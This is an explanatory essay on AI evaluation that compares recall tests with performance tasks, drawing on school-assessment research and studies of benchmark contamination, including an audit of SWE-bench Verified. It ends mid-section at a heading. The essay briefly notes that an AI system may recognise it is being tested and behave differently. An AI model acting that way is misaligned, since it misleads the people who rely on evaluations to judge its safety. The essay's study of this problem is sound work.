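# Recall tests and performance on unseen tasks as measures of AI capability and safety

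## Recall tests, performance tasks and unseen tasks

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a new one is safe to release, and governments and customers use them to check developers' claims. Most evaluations are either recall-style tests or performance tasks. A recall-style test consists of short questions with fixed answers, and a system can pass it by retrieving what it learned in training. A performance task requires the system to produce a piece of work or carry out actions, which people or programs then judge. Researchers disagree about how much either kind of result reveals about a system's behaviour outside the test. Teachers and psychologists had a similar dispute about school examinations more than thirty years ago, and much of their reasoning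 also applies to AI evaluations.

An evaluator can test knowledge of the same software fault through either recall or performance. In the programming language Python, a function can have a default value for an input that the caller leaves out. If that default is an empty list, Python creates the list once, when it defines the function, and reuses it in later calls, so items added in one call are still there in the next. A recall question would describe this symptom and ask which of four explanations is correct. Programming tutorials have covered this mistake for years, so a system trained on them may pick the right answer from the wording alone.

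A performance task on the same fault might use the program behind an online shop, several thousand lines long, in which one customer's goods appear in another customer's basket. The system has to reproduce the fault, trace it to the shared list and fix the code without breaking the rest of the shop. The evaluator then runs checks that the system has not seen. Success is evidence of much more than a remembered fact about Python, but failure is harder to interpret. The system may not have known the fact, may have known it but searched the wrong file, or may have found the fault but broken something else while fixing it. The evaluator can at least use the short question to find out whether the system knew the fact.

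These two tests differ in the form of the response, because the system selects an answer to the question but produces work on the shop program. They also differ in familiarity, because the question is an old one and the evaluator wrote the shop program for the test. People often confuse these two differences, but either can occur without the other.

| | Familiar item | New item |
|---|---|---|
| **The system selects an answer** | The multiple-choice question about the shared list, which tutorials print with its answer | A multiple-choice question about what a short program, fresh from the evaluator's desk, will print |
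| **The system produces work** | Repair of a well-known fault in an open-source program, where the fix has been public for years | Repair of the shop program, which the evaluator has never published |

A task is unseen in the strict sense if neither the task nor a near-copy of it is in the system's training data or available through its tools. Tools matter because a system with web search can look up a publicly available solution that wasn't in its training data.

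Comparisons between "exams" and "real tasks" usually use familiar questions and new repairs, so the two tests differ in both format and familiarity. If a system scores 90 per cent on the questions and 40 per cent on the repairs, it may be poor at producing work or poor at anything unfamiliar, and an evaluator can't tell which from the two scores. To find out, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time, for example by writing new questions in the same four-option format.

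### Proofs from memory

In the late 1980s, American school reformers wanted to replace multiple-choice tests with essays, laboratory experiments and portfolios, and many assumed that open-ended work would require thought. *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment* (Linn, Baker and Dunbar, 1991) warned against that assumption, using the example of a geometry proof. A pupil has to write every line of the proof, but whether the pupil is reasoning or reciting depends on how new the theorem is and what the pupil has practised.

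They also reported a case that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld had described. A geometry teacher in New York had won recognition for superior teaching because his pupils did so well on the Regents examination, a statewide test. He had made them memorise the twelve proofs that might appear on it. The examination had the format a reformer might have asked for, since pupils had to produce proofs. But the course had narrowed to those twelve proofs, and the pupils' marks were a poor measure of their knowledge of geometry.

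A question's difficulty, like its format, doesn't show whether it tests understanding or recall. Linn and colleagues cite a National Academy of Education committee's warning that pupils can memorise calculus formulas as easily as those for the area of a triangle or rectangle, without understanding either. The same caution applies to AI exams advertised as doctorate-level, because a system trained on the relevant paper can answer from recall a question that nearly everyone would find hard.

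An item's place in the table can also change. The California Assessment Program set a question about a boy called James, who knows that the local public university accepts half the students from his school and that a private college also accepts half. He concludes that one or the other will take him, and pupils had to explain why he may be wrong. The answer is that both may accept largely the same students. Linn and colleagues pointed out that if such questions became a regular feature of a test on which teachers' reputations depended, teachers could hand out highly rated answers for pupils to memorize, although the question's advocates had hoped that nobody could teach to it directly. The corresponding process for AI systems is contamination, in which test items or close variants of them appear in training data. The shop program is new to a system whose training ended before the program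 was published, but that system's successor may have been trained on it.

### The case for realistic work

The idea that a test should resemble the work itself is older than the reform movement. E. F. Lindquist argued in 1951 that the items on achievement tests should be as close to the target performance as efficiency, comparability and economy allow. Multiple-choice items measure a skill indirectly, as when grammar questions are used to indicate the ability to write. When people treat the indicator as the goal, it loses its value, and the damage is greater the further the indicator is from the goal.

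Grant Wiggins, a school reformer, popularised the term authentic assessment for tests that resemble work outside the test. His 1989 article "A True Test" defined authentic tests as "representative challenges within a given discipline", a definition he quoted almost 25 years later in *What is “authentic assessment”?*. Such tests stress depth more than breadth, and their problems are somewhat ambiguous, as real problems are. He argued that pupils need to do what adults in a field do, which is complex work rather than exam questions. He compared test items to drills and whole problems to the game. He thought schools needed both, but that the way they built and weighted their tests had to show pupils that solving whole problems was the goal.

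Wiggins denied that authentic meant practical or hands-on. One of his favourite tasks starts from Pythagoras's theorem, that the squares drawn on the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle have the same total area as the square on the longest side. He asked pupils whether the relation might also hold for rhombuses and other shapes. The task needs only pencil and paper, but it counts as authentic because mathematicians look for more general versions of theorems. Conversely, a performance task can be inauthentic. For example, an AI test with a simulated office and inbox resembles office work only as much as the problems in it do.

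One part of Wiggins's scheme transfers badly to AI. His list of the features of authentic assessment includes tasks that are known in advance and tasks that recur, like the games of a season. That is sensible for a football team, which knows the rules and the fixture list and still has to play the match. But if an evaluator publishes a software repair task with its solution, a later system may simply reproduce the solution. AI evaluators can preserve part of the openness Wiggins wanted by publishing the kind of task they set and the criteria for judging it, but they have to keep the particular items private if those items are to stay unseen.

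A reader of the essay objected that conventional mathematics tests cover a broad range of knowledge and skills efficiently, and that basic skills need their own explicit assessment. Wiggins agreed that the tests were efficient but replied that they were not valid enough for the long-term purposes of teaching mathematics, which for him meant transfer, the use of what pupils have learned on different kinds of problems. The objection still has some force, because in a week an evaluator can give a system thousands of short questions or far fewer long tasks, and breadth is useful when nobody knows where the gaps are.

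Medical educators needed to know whether students who did well on paper could also treat a patient, so in 1990 George Miller, an American specialist in medical education, proposed four levels of assessment. A student *knows* the relevant facts, *knows how* to apply them to a case on paper, *shows how* in front of an examiner, perhaps with an actor as the patient, and *does* it in daily practice. In software, a question about the shared list is at the first level, a written plan for repairing the shop is at the second, and the repair itself, inside a test environment, is at the third. Only the system's record on a company's own code is at the fourth.

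Miller's ladder ranks tests by how close they are to practice and doesn't consider whether the task is new to the person tested. A medical student can rehearse a consultation with an actor as thoroughly as the New York pupils rehearsed their proofs. For AI, the ladder is perhaps most useful for drawing attention to the gap between its top two rungs, because a system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This problem matters more for safety than for skill.

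### What realism leaves unproved

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, agreed that performance tasks had promise, but his paper *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (1992) analysed "authenticity" and "directness" as promissory claims. Each is a promise that the test has avoided one of the two main ways a test can fail to measure its construct, the ability or disposition that the tester wants to measure.

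The first failing, which authenticity is meant to avoid, is that the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. A software exam made up of questions about Python's rules, for example, does not test the search through unfamiliar code. The second, which directness is meant to avoid, is that something irrelevant to the construct affects the score. Messick explained in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that such influences can raise or lower scores. A history test written in difficult prose understates how much history poor readers know, and a sight-reading test overstates a musician's ability if the musician has already practised the piece. Contamination inflates an AI model's score in the same way. A clumsy harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test, can instead lower the score by hiding an ability that the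 model has.

Realistic tasks can have both failings. A rich setting contains clues, and Messick stressed that it matters whether the clues people respond to are part of the construct. If the shop program comes with a file whose name identifies the broken function, a system can find the fault without the search the task was supposed to require. Evaluators may also disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what the American mathematics teachers' council called mathematical power. Similarly, web search spoils a test of what a model can work out unaided, but it belongs in any fair test of a working programmer's assistant.

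Linn and colleagues turned similar worries into eight criteria for judging an assessment:

- its consequences for teaching and learning
- fairness
- transfer and generalisability
- the complexity of the thinking it calls for
- the quality of its content
- the coverage of its content
- its meaningfulness to pupils and teachers
- cost and efficiency

The criteria were meant for every format, and not all of them favour performance tasks. Fixed-answer tests are much cheaper and may well cover more material. A tester can set fewer tasks when each one is long, so the score depends more on which tasks happen to be chosen.

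Some evidence went against the reformers' hopes that performance tasks would narrow the gaps between groups of pupils. In the American national assessments of 1988, the gap between the average reading scores of White and Black pupils was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.67 standard deviations at the three grades tested. Most of the reading items were multiple-choice. The gap was about the same in writing, where pupils composed essays, at 0.72, 0.68 and 0.62. These figures are about groups of children and don't bear directly on machines, but they give reason not to expect a new format to correct a comparison by itself.

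Two of the criteria apply to AI with little adjustment. Linn and colleagues thought it reasonable to include problems that need a calculator in a survey with nothing at stake, even if some pupils had no calculator at home. Equal access became important once the results carried rewards or penalties. A comparison between two AI models likewise depends on whether both had the same tools, or at least tools that suited them equally well. Under the criterion of consequences, Linn and colleagues feared that a writing test with a 20-minute limit would lead schools to drill pupils in writing short compositions to a formula that examiners liked. A developer who tunes a model to do well on a popular set of performance tasks can cause the same distortion, even if the tasks are realistic.

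Meaningfulness is the hardest of the eight to apply to AI systems. It concerns whether pupils find a task worth their effort, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be.

### Two reasons for setting a task

Whether this matters depends on why the evaluator set the task. Messick distinguished task-driven from construct-driven assessment. Task-driven assessment is concerned with the performance itself, as when judges mark a dive or a shop owner wants this particular basket to work. Construct-driven assessment uses the performance as evidence of knowledge, skill or some other attribute. In *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity* (1994), Messick observed that assessors use performance far more often as evidence of an attribute than for its own sake.

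Whether recall matters depends on the claim being made. The shop owner need not care whether the system repaired the basket by recalling an identical fault, since the shop now works. But a developer who cites that repair as evidence that the system can debug unfamiliar programs is making a claim about a construct, so someone has to rule out recall as a rival explanation. Quite a few disputes over AI results arise because one side points to the finished work, which is real, while the other doubts the ability it is supposed to demonstrate.

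The distinction between recall and reasoning matters a little less for dangerous capabilities. If a system gives a novice a working recipe for a poison, the harm is the same whether the system remembered the recipe or worked it out, so a task-driven reading is right for that recipe. Estimating what the system could do with a poison that nobody has described requires the other reading, because the system can't have memorized a recipe for it.

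### Validity and information

Messick describes validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the way people interpret test scores and act on them. Validity is therefore a property of the score's meaning rather than of the test. A score of 90 per cent on a Python exam may be good evidence that a system has absorbed the standard tutorials but weak evidence that a company can trust it with an online shop. A claim that a benchmark is valid is incomplete unless it names the interpretation. Messick held that the same standard applies to every format, because testers infer something from a score whether they use multiple-choice papers or performance tasks.

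A second quantity matters to anyone choosing between tests. The information in a result is how much that result should change what we expect of the system outside the test. It depends on how likely the result would be if the claim in question were true, and how likely if it were false. In symbols, for a claim C and a pass on the test:

odds of C after a pass = odds of C before × P(pass if C is true) ÷ P(pass if C is false)

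In an example with invented figures, an evaluator starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a system can repair faults in unfamiliar programs. Systems with this ability pass a recall-style exam 95 per cent of the time, and systems without it pass 80 per cent of the time, because the answers are all in the tutorials. A pass therefore raises the evaluator's estimate to about 54 per cent. On an unseen repair, systems with the ability succeed 70 per cent of the time and systems without it 10 per cent, so a success raises the estimate from 50 to about 88 per cent.

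Failing the exam lowers the estimate more than failing the repair does, to 20 per cent rather than 25, because a capable system fails a hard task fairly often. Failing an easy exam is therefore quite informative, but on these figures it happens in one case out of eight. Averaged over passes and failures, the exam moves the evaluator's estimate by 7.5 percentage points and the repair moves it by 30.

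Most of the difference comes from the chance that a system without the ability passes anyway. Contamination raises that chance, and it can affect performance tasks as well as exams. If the solution to a repair task is public, the chance might be 80 per cent instead of 10, and the task would lose its advantage over the exam.

A test can also be valid but uninformative. If a system has already repaired five hundred unseen programs, one more repair is sound evidence of its ability, but the evaluator learns almost nothing from it because the result was so predictable.

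### How AI came to sit exams

Researchers adopted the examination for language models partly because it was convenient. By the late 2010s they had models that could attempt almost any subject in text, and they wanted a single broad measure that a computer could score. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, became the standard. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. In the original procedure, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and took the most probable letter as its answer, so the model did not need to write one.

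Guessing on MMLU would give a score of 25 per cent. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored about 44 per cent, and the researchers estimated that human experts would reach about 90. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4. For those few years MMLU, like other broad exams, was a good way to rank models across many subjects with little effort. It became less useful as the leading scores converged near the top.

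The test was limited evidence of ability from the start, because models may have seen its questions in training. Students had collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the American medical licensing examination and for graduate-school admission, and developers train language models on large amounts of text from the web.

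## How earlier exposure to test items raises scores

The fact that MMLU's questions were on the web doesn't show how many points any model gained from them. The gain depends on how many items the model met in training, and on how much better it does on those items than on the rest. If c is the share of a test's items that leaked into the training data, then

observed score = (1 − c) × score on unseen items + c × score on leaked items

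Suppose 40 per cent of a test's items leaked, and a model gets 95 per cent of those right but only 60 per cent of the others. Its score is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 95, or 74 per cent. If the leaked items are no easier than the others, exposure has added 14 points. A second model that has seen none of the items and gets 70 per cent right would rank lower, even though it is ten points better on new questions.

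An evaluator who sees only a score of 74 per cent can't tell whether the model had seen none of the test items before, or had seen 20 per cent of them and got about 69 per cent of the rest right. To find out, the evaluator has to write new items that match the old ones and measure the model's score on those.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems without any help from AI. The new set, called GSM1k, was written to match GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems published by OpenAI in 2021. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20. Human solvers also completed about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes.

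Some models, mainly in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems tended to show larger drops, though the relationship was moderate. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop did not mean that a model could only recite.

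Those models are long out of date, and comparisons of this kind can't show what caused the gap. Other researchers have since deliberately added test items to training data to find out when exposure affects scores.

### Verbatim copies

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If a test question and its answer appear repeatedly in that text, the model can memorize them.

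Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero. For these models, the score measured only how often the exact text had appeared in training. But the models were too small to do any competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show how memorized answers affect the scores of a model that can already solve some of the problems.

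Longer solutions were also harder to reproduce from memory when the model's output was partly random. Developers often add randomness by raising a setting called the temperature, so that a model does not always choose the most likely next token, and one stray token can throw off a memorised solution. In the largest model, trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100 per cent on solutions of 400. Memorisation should therefore help less on performance tasks than on multiple-choice questions, because a long piece of work is harder to recite than a single letter, but only if the part the model has to remember is long.

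It takes far fewer copies to raise scores on multiple-choice questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, at random points in the training text and held back another 10,000 questions for comparison. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model whose developers recommended it.

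| Model size (parameters) | Questions held back | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

In the largest of these models, four copies added more than 15 points. But Bordt and colleagues found that the gain can disappear. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when the training text was twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no measurable effect when it was fifteen times that amount. In another run they inserted all the copies early, and after five Chinchilla amounts of clean text even 144 copies no longer affected accuracy. They also tested OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Four exposures raised its scores by 17 points on average, and 87 per cent of that gain was gone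 after 13 per cent of the remaining training.

Many developers now train well past the Chinchilla ratio, so a few copies of a test item early in a long run may make no difference to the final score. This limits what anyone can conclude from finding a test item in a training set. But the effect of early copies fades only if the model keeps training on new text, and Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for items that recurred throughout training, as the questions of a popular benchmark may well do. Items that enter during the last stages, when developers train a model on questions and answers, would also have little later training to weaken their effect.

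### Paraphrases and semantic duplicates

The small models in the MATH experiment lost their whole gain when the wording changed, but larger models can keep some of theirs. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on 2,048 sets of short database and Python tasks. In each task, the model had to choose one of four values to complete a program. A private list assigned an arbitrary correct value to each task's code name, and nothing in the task revealed it. Skill therefore did not help, and a model that had not seen the answer could expect to score 25 per cent.

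For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves. One adapter's training data contained the answers to half the tasks, repeated many times, and the other's contained the answers to the other half. Singh compared the two adapters' results on each task, so the gain from seeing the answers could not come from the exposed tasks being easier.

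Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after renaming tables, columns and fields. The reworded tasks kept the code name, the cue that the adapters had learned to link to the answer, so the gain after rewording does not contradict the MATH result. A real benchmark question may keep a similar cue when paraphrased, such as an unusual name or a distinctive set of options.

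Evaluators cannot correct a real score by subtracting these figures, because Singh chose how often to repeat each answer and used tasks on which ability made no difference. The experiment does show that exposure alone raises scores, which is hard to prove from a finished model whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect.

A training example can also teach a model to solve a test item without sharing the item's wording. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning lists inside lists into one plain list. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found training text containing a function that does the same job with different names and code. They call such an example a semantic duplicate, meaning that a model that learns to solve it has learned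 enough to solve the test item. A score on items like these measures whether the model has learned the method and can recognise where it applies, but doesn't show that the model could have devised the method.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 to find out how common such duplicates are. They used a 1 per cent sample of the data from the main stage of training and all the data from the later stages. A program converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared these lists to find the training examples closest to each test item. A judge model then classified each of these examples as a true duplicate or not. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The researchers also happened to find word-for-word copies of about half the test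 items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected this.

The researchers then measured what duplicates do to scores. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent. It rose by about as much on the half that had no duplicates in the training data, and it made little difference whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. The other benchmarks behaved differently:

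- On ZebraLogic, exact copies added 11.5 points on the items they matched and 6.5 on the others. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered the score.
- On MBPP, exact copies added 16.6 points on the matched items and 2.4 on the others, while semantic duplicates added 8.7 and 7.2.

A final experiment included duplicates of test items at a rate meant to be realistic. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They included duplicates of MuSR items at the same rate in a training set of 10,000 examples, and trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on it. On MuSR items without duplicates, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because the clean version got worse during training.

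That is probably more exposure than most benchmarks get. MBPP's exercises are so elementary that almost any large collection of code contains their solutions, but the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They duplicated 125 items at once, so one training example in twenty was a MuSR problem. Ordinary training data would contain that much of a single puzzle type only if someone had put it there.

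### Practice on one type of task

The model improved on the other half of MuSR because it had practised on many problems built in the same way, although it had not seen those items or their duplicates. The mixture formula wrongly assumes that exposure doesn't affect the score on unseen items. In the invented example, the 60 per cent score on unseen items might have been 50 before the model practised on the other items. A new test in the old style, such as GSM1k, doesn't reveal this effect, because practice on school arithmetic helps with new problems as well as old ones.

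Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish task contamination, in which a model has trained on many examples of a type of task, from leaked test items. They compare a hypothetical model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8k with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to search for a solution to the next problem in several steps, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. The second model's score then measures fluency in that type of question. Nobody knows how many examples a model would need to move from searching to completing a pattern, or whether there is a specific threshold.

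Practice also teaches the conventions of a test. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematician who prepares for the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving every past problem. The mathematician learns a lot of mathematics, but also learns that every assumption in a problem is needed and that the statement to prove is always true. Neither holds in research, so the competition score overstates general skill.

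Practice is also how people learn, and contamination is hard to separate from teaching. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different set of programming exercises, from 55 to 67 per cent, so the model had learned something useful beyond the one test. In the MuSR experiment, Olmo 3's score on the comparison benchmark didn't change, but it was close to chance throughout, so that benchmark was a poor test of wider learning. Spiesberger and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may be aiming to cover all common tasks in training. A company that only needs a model to do school arithmetic has no reason to object to that.

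### Detecting exposure

The oldest way to detect test items in training data is to search for shared text. A developer cuts each item into short overlapping runs of words, searches the training data for the same runs, and removes or reports the matches. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. This method misses reworded versions of test items. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of them.

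Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they search the web. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked up 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if more than 30 per cent of its eight-word runs appeared in the top five search results and the correct answer appeared there too. They flagged 13.8 per cent of the questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7 per cent, which is six of its nine questions. A web match shows that a question could have been in a model's training data, but not that it was, or that it raised the model's score. The paper's estimate that contamination adds about 4 points comes from multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not from measuring the effect.

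In a more direct check from the same audit, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote 100 MMLU questions in new words, and also in a form that described people and things instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5 per cent to 56.4 on the reworded questions and 54.5 on the indirect ones. Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o lost none. Rewriting can make a question harder, particularly when the model has to work out who or what a description refers to, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop. The largest drops were about 20 points, in law and ethics, but each subject had around 17 questions, so a drop of that size amounts to three or four questions.

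Another method is to ask a model for text it could know only from having seen the test. The evaluator hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, shows the model everything else, including which answer is correct, and asks for the missing text. In Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2 per cent of the time, and at least half of its words 45.8 per cent of the time. In a second test, with one word missing from the question, they supplied the exact word 47.4 per cent of the time. The audit counted a question as memorised if a model supplied either the missing word or at least half the words of the hidden option, which gives its headline figure of 72.5 per cent.

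That figure is probably too high. Language models are trained to fill in missing words, and they can often do so in sentences they have never seen. A hidden answer option can also be predictable from the others. If the other three are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth is clearly "false, false". The audit compared its results with random guessing, but the fair comparison is with the same test on new questions that no model has seen. DeepSeek-R1's results also need caution. It answered only 29 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is close to guessing, so the test software may have misread its answers. Failing to fill the gap is also weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a question, because it may have learned the right answer without memorising the wording of the wrong ones.

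The most reliable method for a whole benchmark uses the model's own probabilities. Zawalski and colleagues call it CoDeC, for Contamination Detection via Context, and it has four steps:

1. Take an item from the benchmark and record the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens, as a measure of the model's confidence.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of it and measure the confidence again.
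3. Note whether confidence in the original item rose or fell.
4. Repeat for the other items. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which confidence fell.

An extra example usually raises the model's confidence on a benchmark that is new to it, because the example shows the style and subject matter. If the model trained on the benchmark, the example adds little and can disrupt the memorised sequence, so confidence often falls. Zawalski and colleagues tested this on models with public training data, comparing sets of text the models had trained on with sets published later. The set used in training had the higher score in 99.9 per cent of these pairwise comparisons, against 89.6 per cent for the best of three older methods.

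CoDeC scores above 80 per cent are a warning sign, and most new benchmarks score below 20. Some reach 60, either because the model trained on related material or because the items have so little in common that an extra example only adds noise. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. CoDeC doesn't classify individual items, so it can't supply the c in the mixture formula. It also needs token probabilities, which companies often don't release for their leading models. Training on part of MMLU also raised the scores of other MMLU questions, so a high score may reflect practice on related questions as well as copying.

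Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC to check the benchmarks in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. On GSM8k, Qwen3-4B scored 28.2 per cent and Falcon3-3B 78.1, against 1.3 for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the benchmark. On MATH the three scored 45.9, 70.8 and 14.9. The researchers inferred that models could solve much of MATH by recall, but CoDeC can't establish that, particularly from a score of 45.9. They also made a version of GSM8k in which plus, minus, times and divide had new meanings that each problem spelled out, and all five models they tested had CoDeC scores of zero on it. That fits with the altered problems being new, but the zeros could also come from the new layout the problems share, because an example of the layout would raise a model's confidence whether or not it knew the underlying problem.

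### Recall in a software repair task

Most of this evidence concerns short problems with fixed answers, but SWE-bench Verified is a performance task, and for about eighteen months it was the standard test of AI programming. Its problems come from real faults that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

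By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the problems that models still failed. The company picked out 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

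- In 49 problems the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
- In 26 the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
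- The other 7 had various other flaws.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 audited problems, which models had found hard. Nobody audited the other 362. The 82 flawed problems are about 16 per cent of all 500, so if an honest solution passed none of them, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84 per cent, and the leading models were already close to that.

OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, information that was in the project's published release notes. Earlier exposure raises scores on a flawed test like this, because a capable programmer who has never seen the fix has no reason to choose the required name.

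To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 had the task's description, original fix and tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its complete fix from only the task's identification number.

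The fix that GPT-5.2 remembered added two lines, and Gemini's changed the end of one expression in two places. Fixes this short are easier to recite than long answers, though finding one may require a model to search thousands of lines of code. A model that remembers the fix can skip that search, which was supposed to test its skill. The New York pupils who memorized twelve proofs had skipped the reasoning in the same way.

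OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 fixes each model could reproduce, or how many points exposure had added to its score. A model that can recite a fix when prompted may also have been able to work it out. The audit therefore shows that a higher score on this benchmark was no longer good evidence of better programming, but not that the models were poor programmers. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall and no fix reproduced in full. Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark as well.

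## How tasks are kept unseen and how new they really are

When models have partly memorised a benchmark, evaluators can replace it with new tasks, but these vary widely in how new they really are. In a school problem, for example, pupils might work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 50. An evaluator could make a new item by changing a little of this problem or a lot.

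| Degree of newness | Example | What a system can reuse from training |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The baker fills 7 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 50 | The whole method |
| New wording | A gardener plants 6 rows of 12 bulbs, and frost kills 50 | The whole method, once the system recognises it |
| New combination of known steps | The baker shares the unsold rolls among three shops in proportion to last week's sales, then bills each shop in its own currency | Each step, but not the plan |
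| New kind of task | A puzzle game comes without instructions, and the player has to find out how to win | General habits, such as changing one thing at a time |

A system that solves the problem with new numbers has done more than repeat "22", but this success gives little reason to expect it to cope with the game. How new a task is also depends on what the system has practised. Newness is also separate from difficulty. If the baker fills 6,718 trays, a system may fail because the multiplication is harder, and an evaluator could mistake that for trouble with anything unfamiliar.

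### Dates and secrecy

The simplest way to get an unseen task is to write or find one that dates from after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its cutoff. The model can't have learned from guides to that game, but the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the first one for years. A task newer than the training data can still resemble older tasks that the data includes. It also stops being unseen once a later model trains on it.

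Private test sets can stay unseen longer. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, certifies scores on hidden tasks and has set up a panel of outside academics to audit its testing. But an evaluator has to send the tasks to a company's servers to test a model that runs only there, so secrecy depends partly on the company not keeping them. Five AI companies also sponsor the foundation. Both facts are good reasons for an audit, though neither shows that a developer has studied the hidden tasks.

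Secrecy doesn't prevent practice either, because a developer can use the public examples as patterns for thousands of similar tasks.

### Altered items and invented languages

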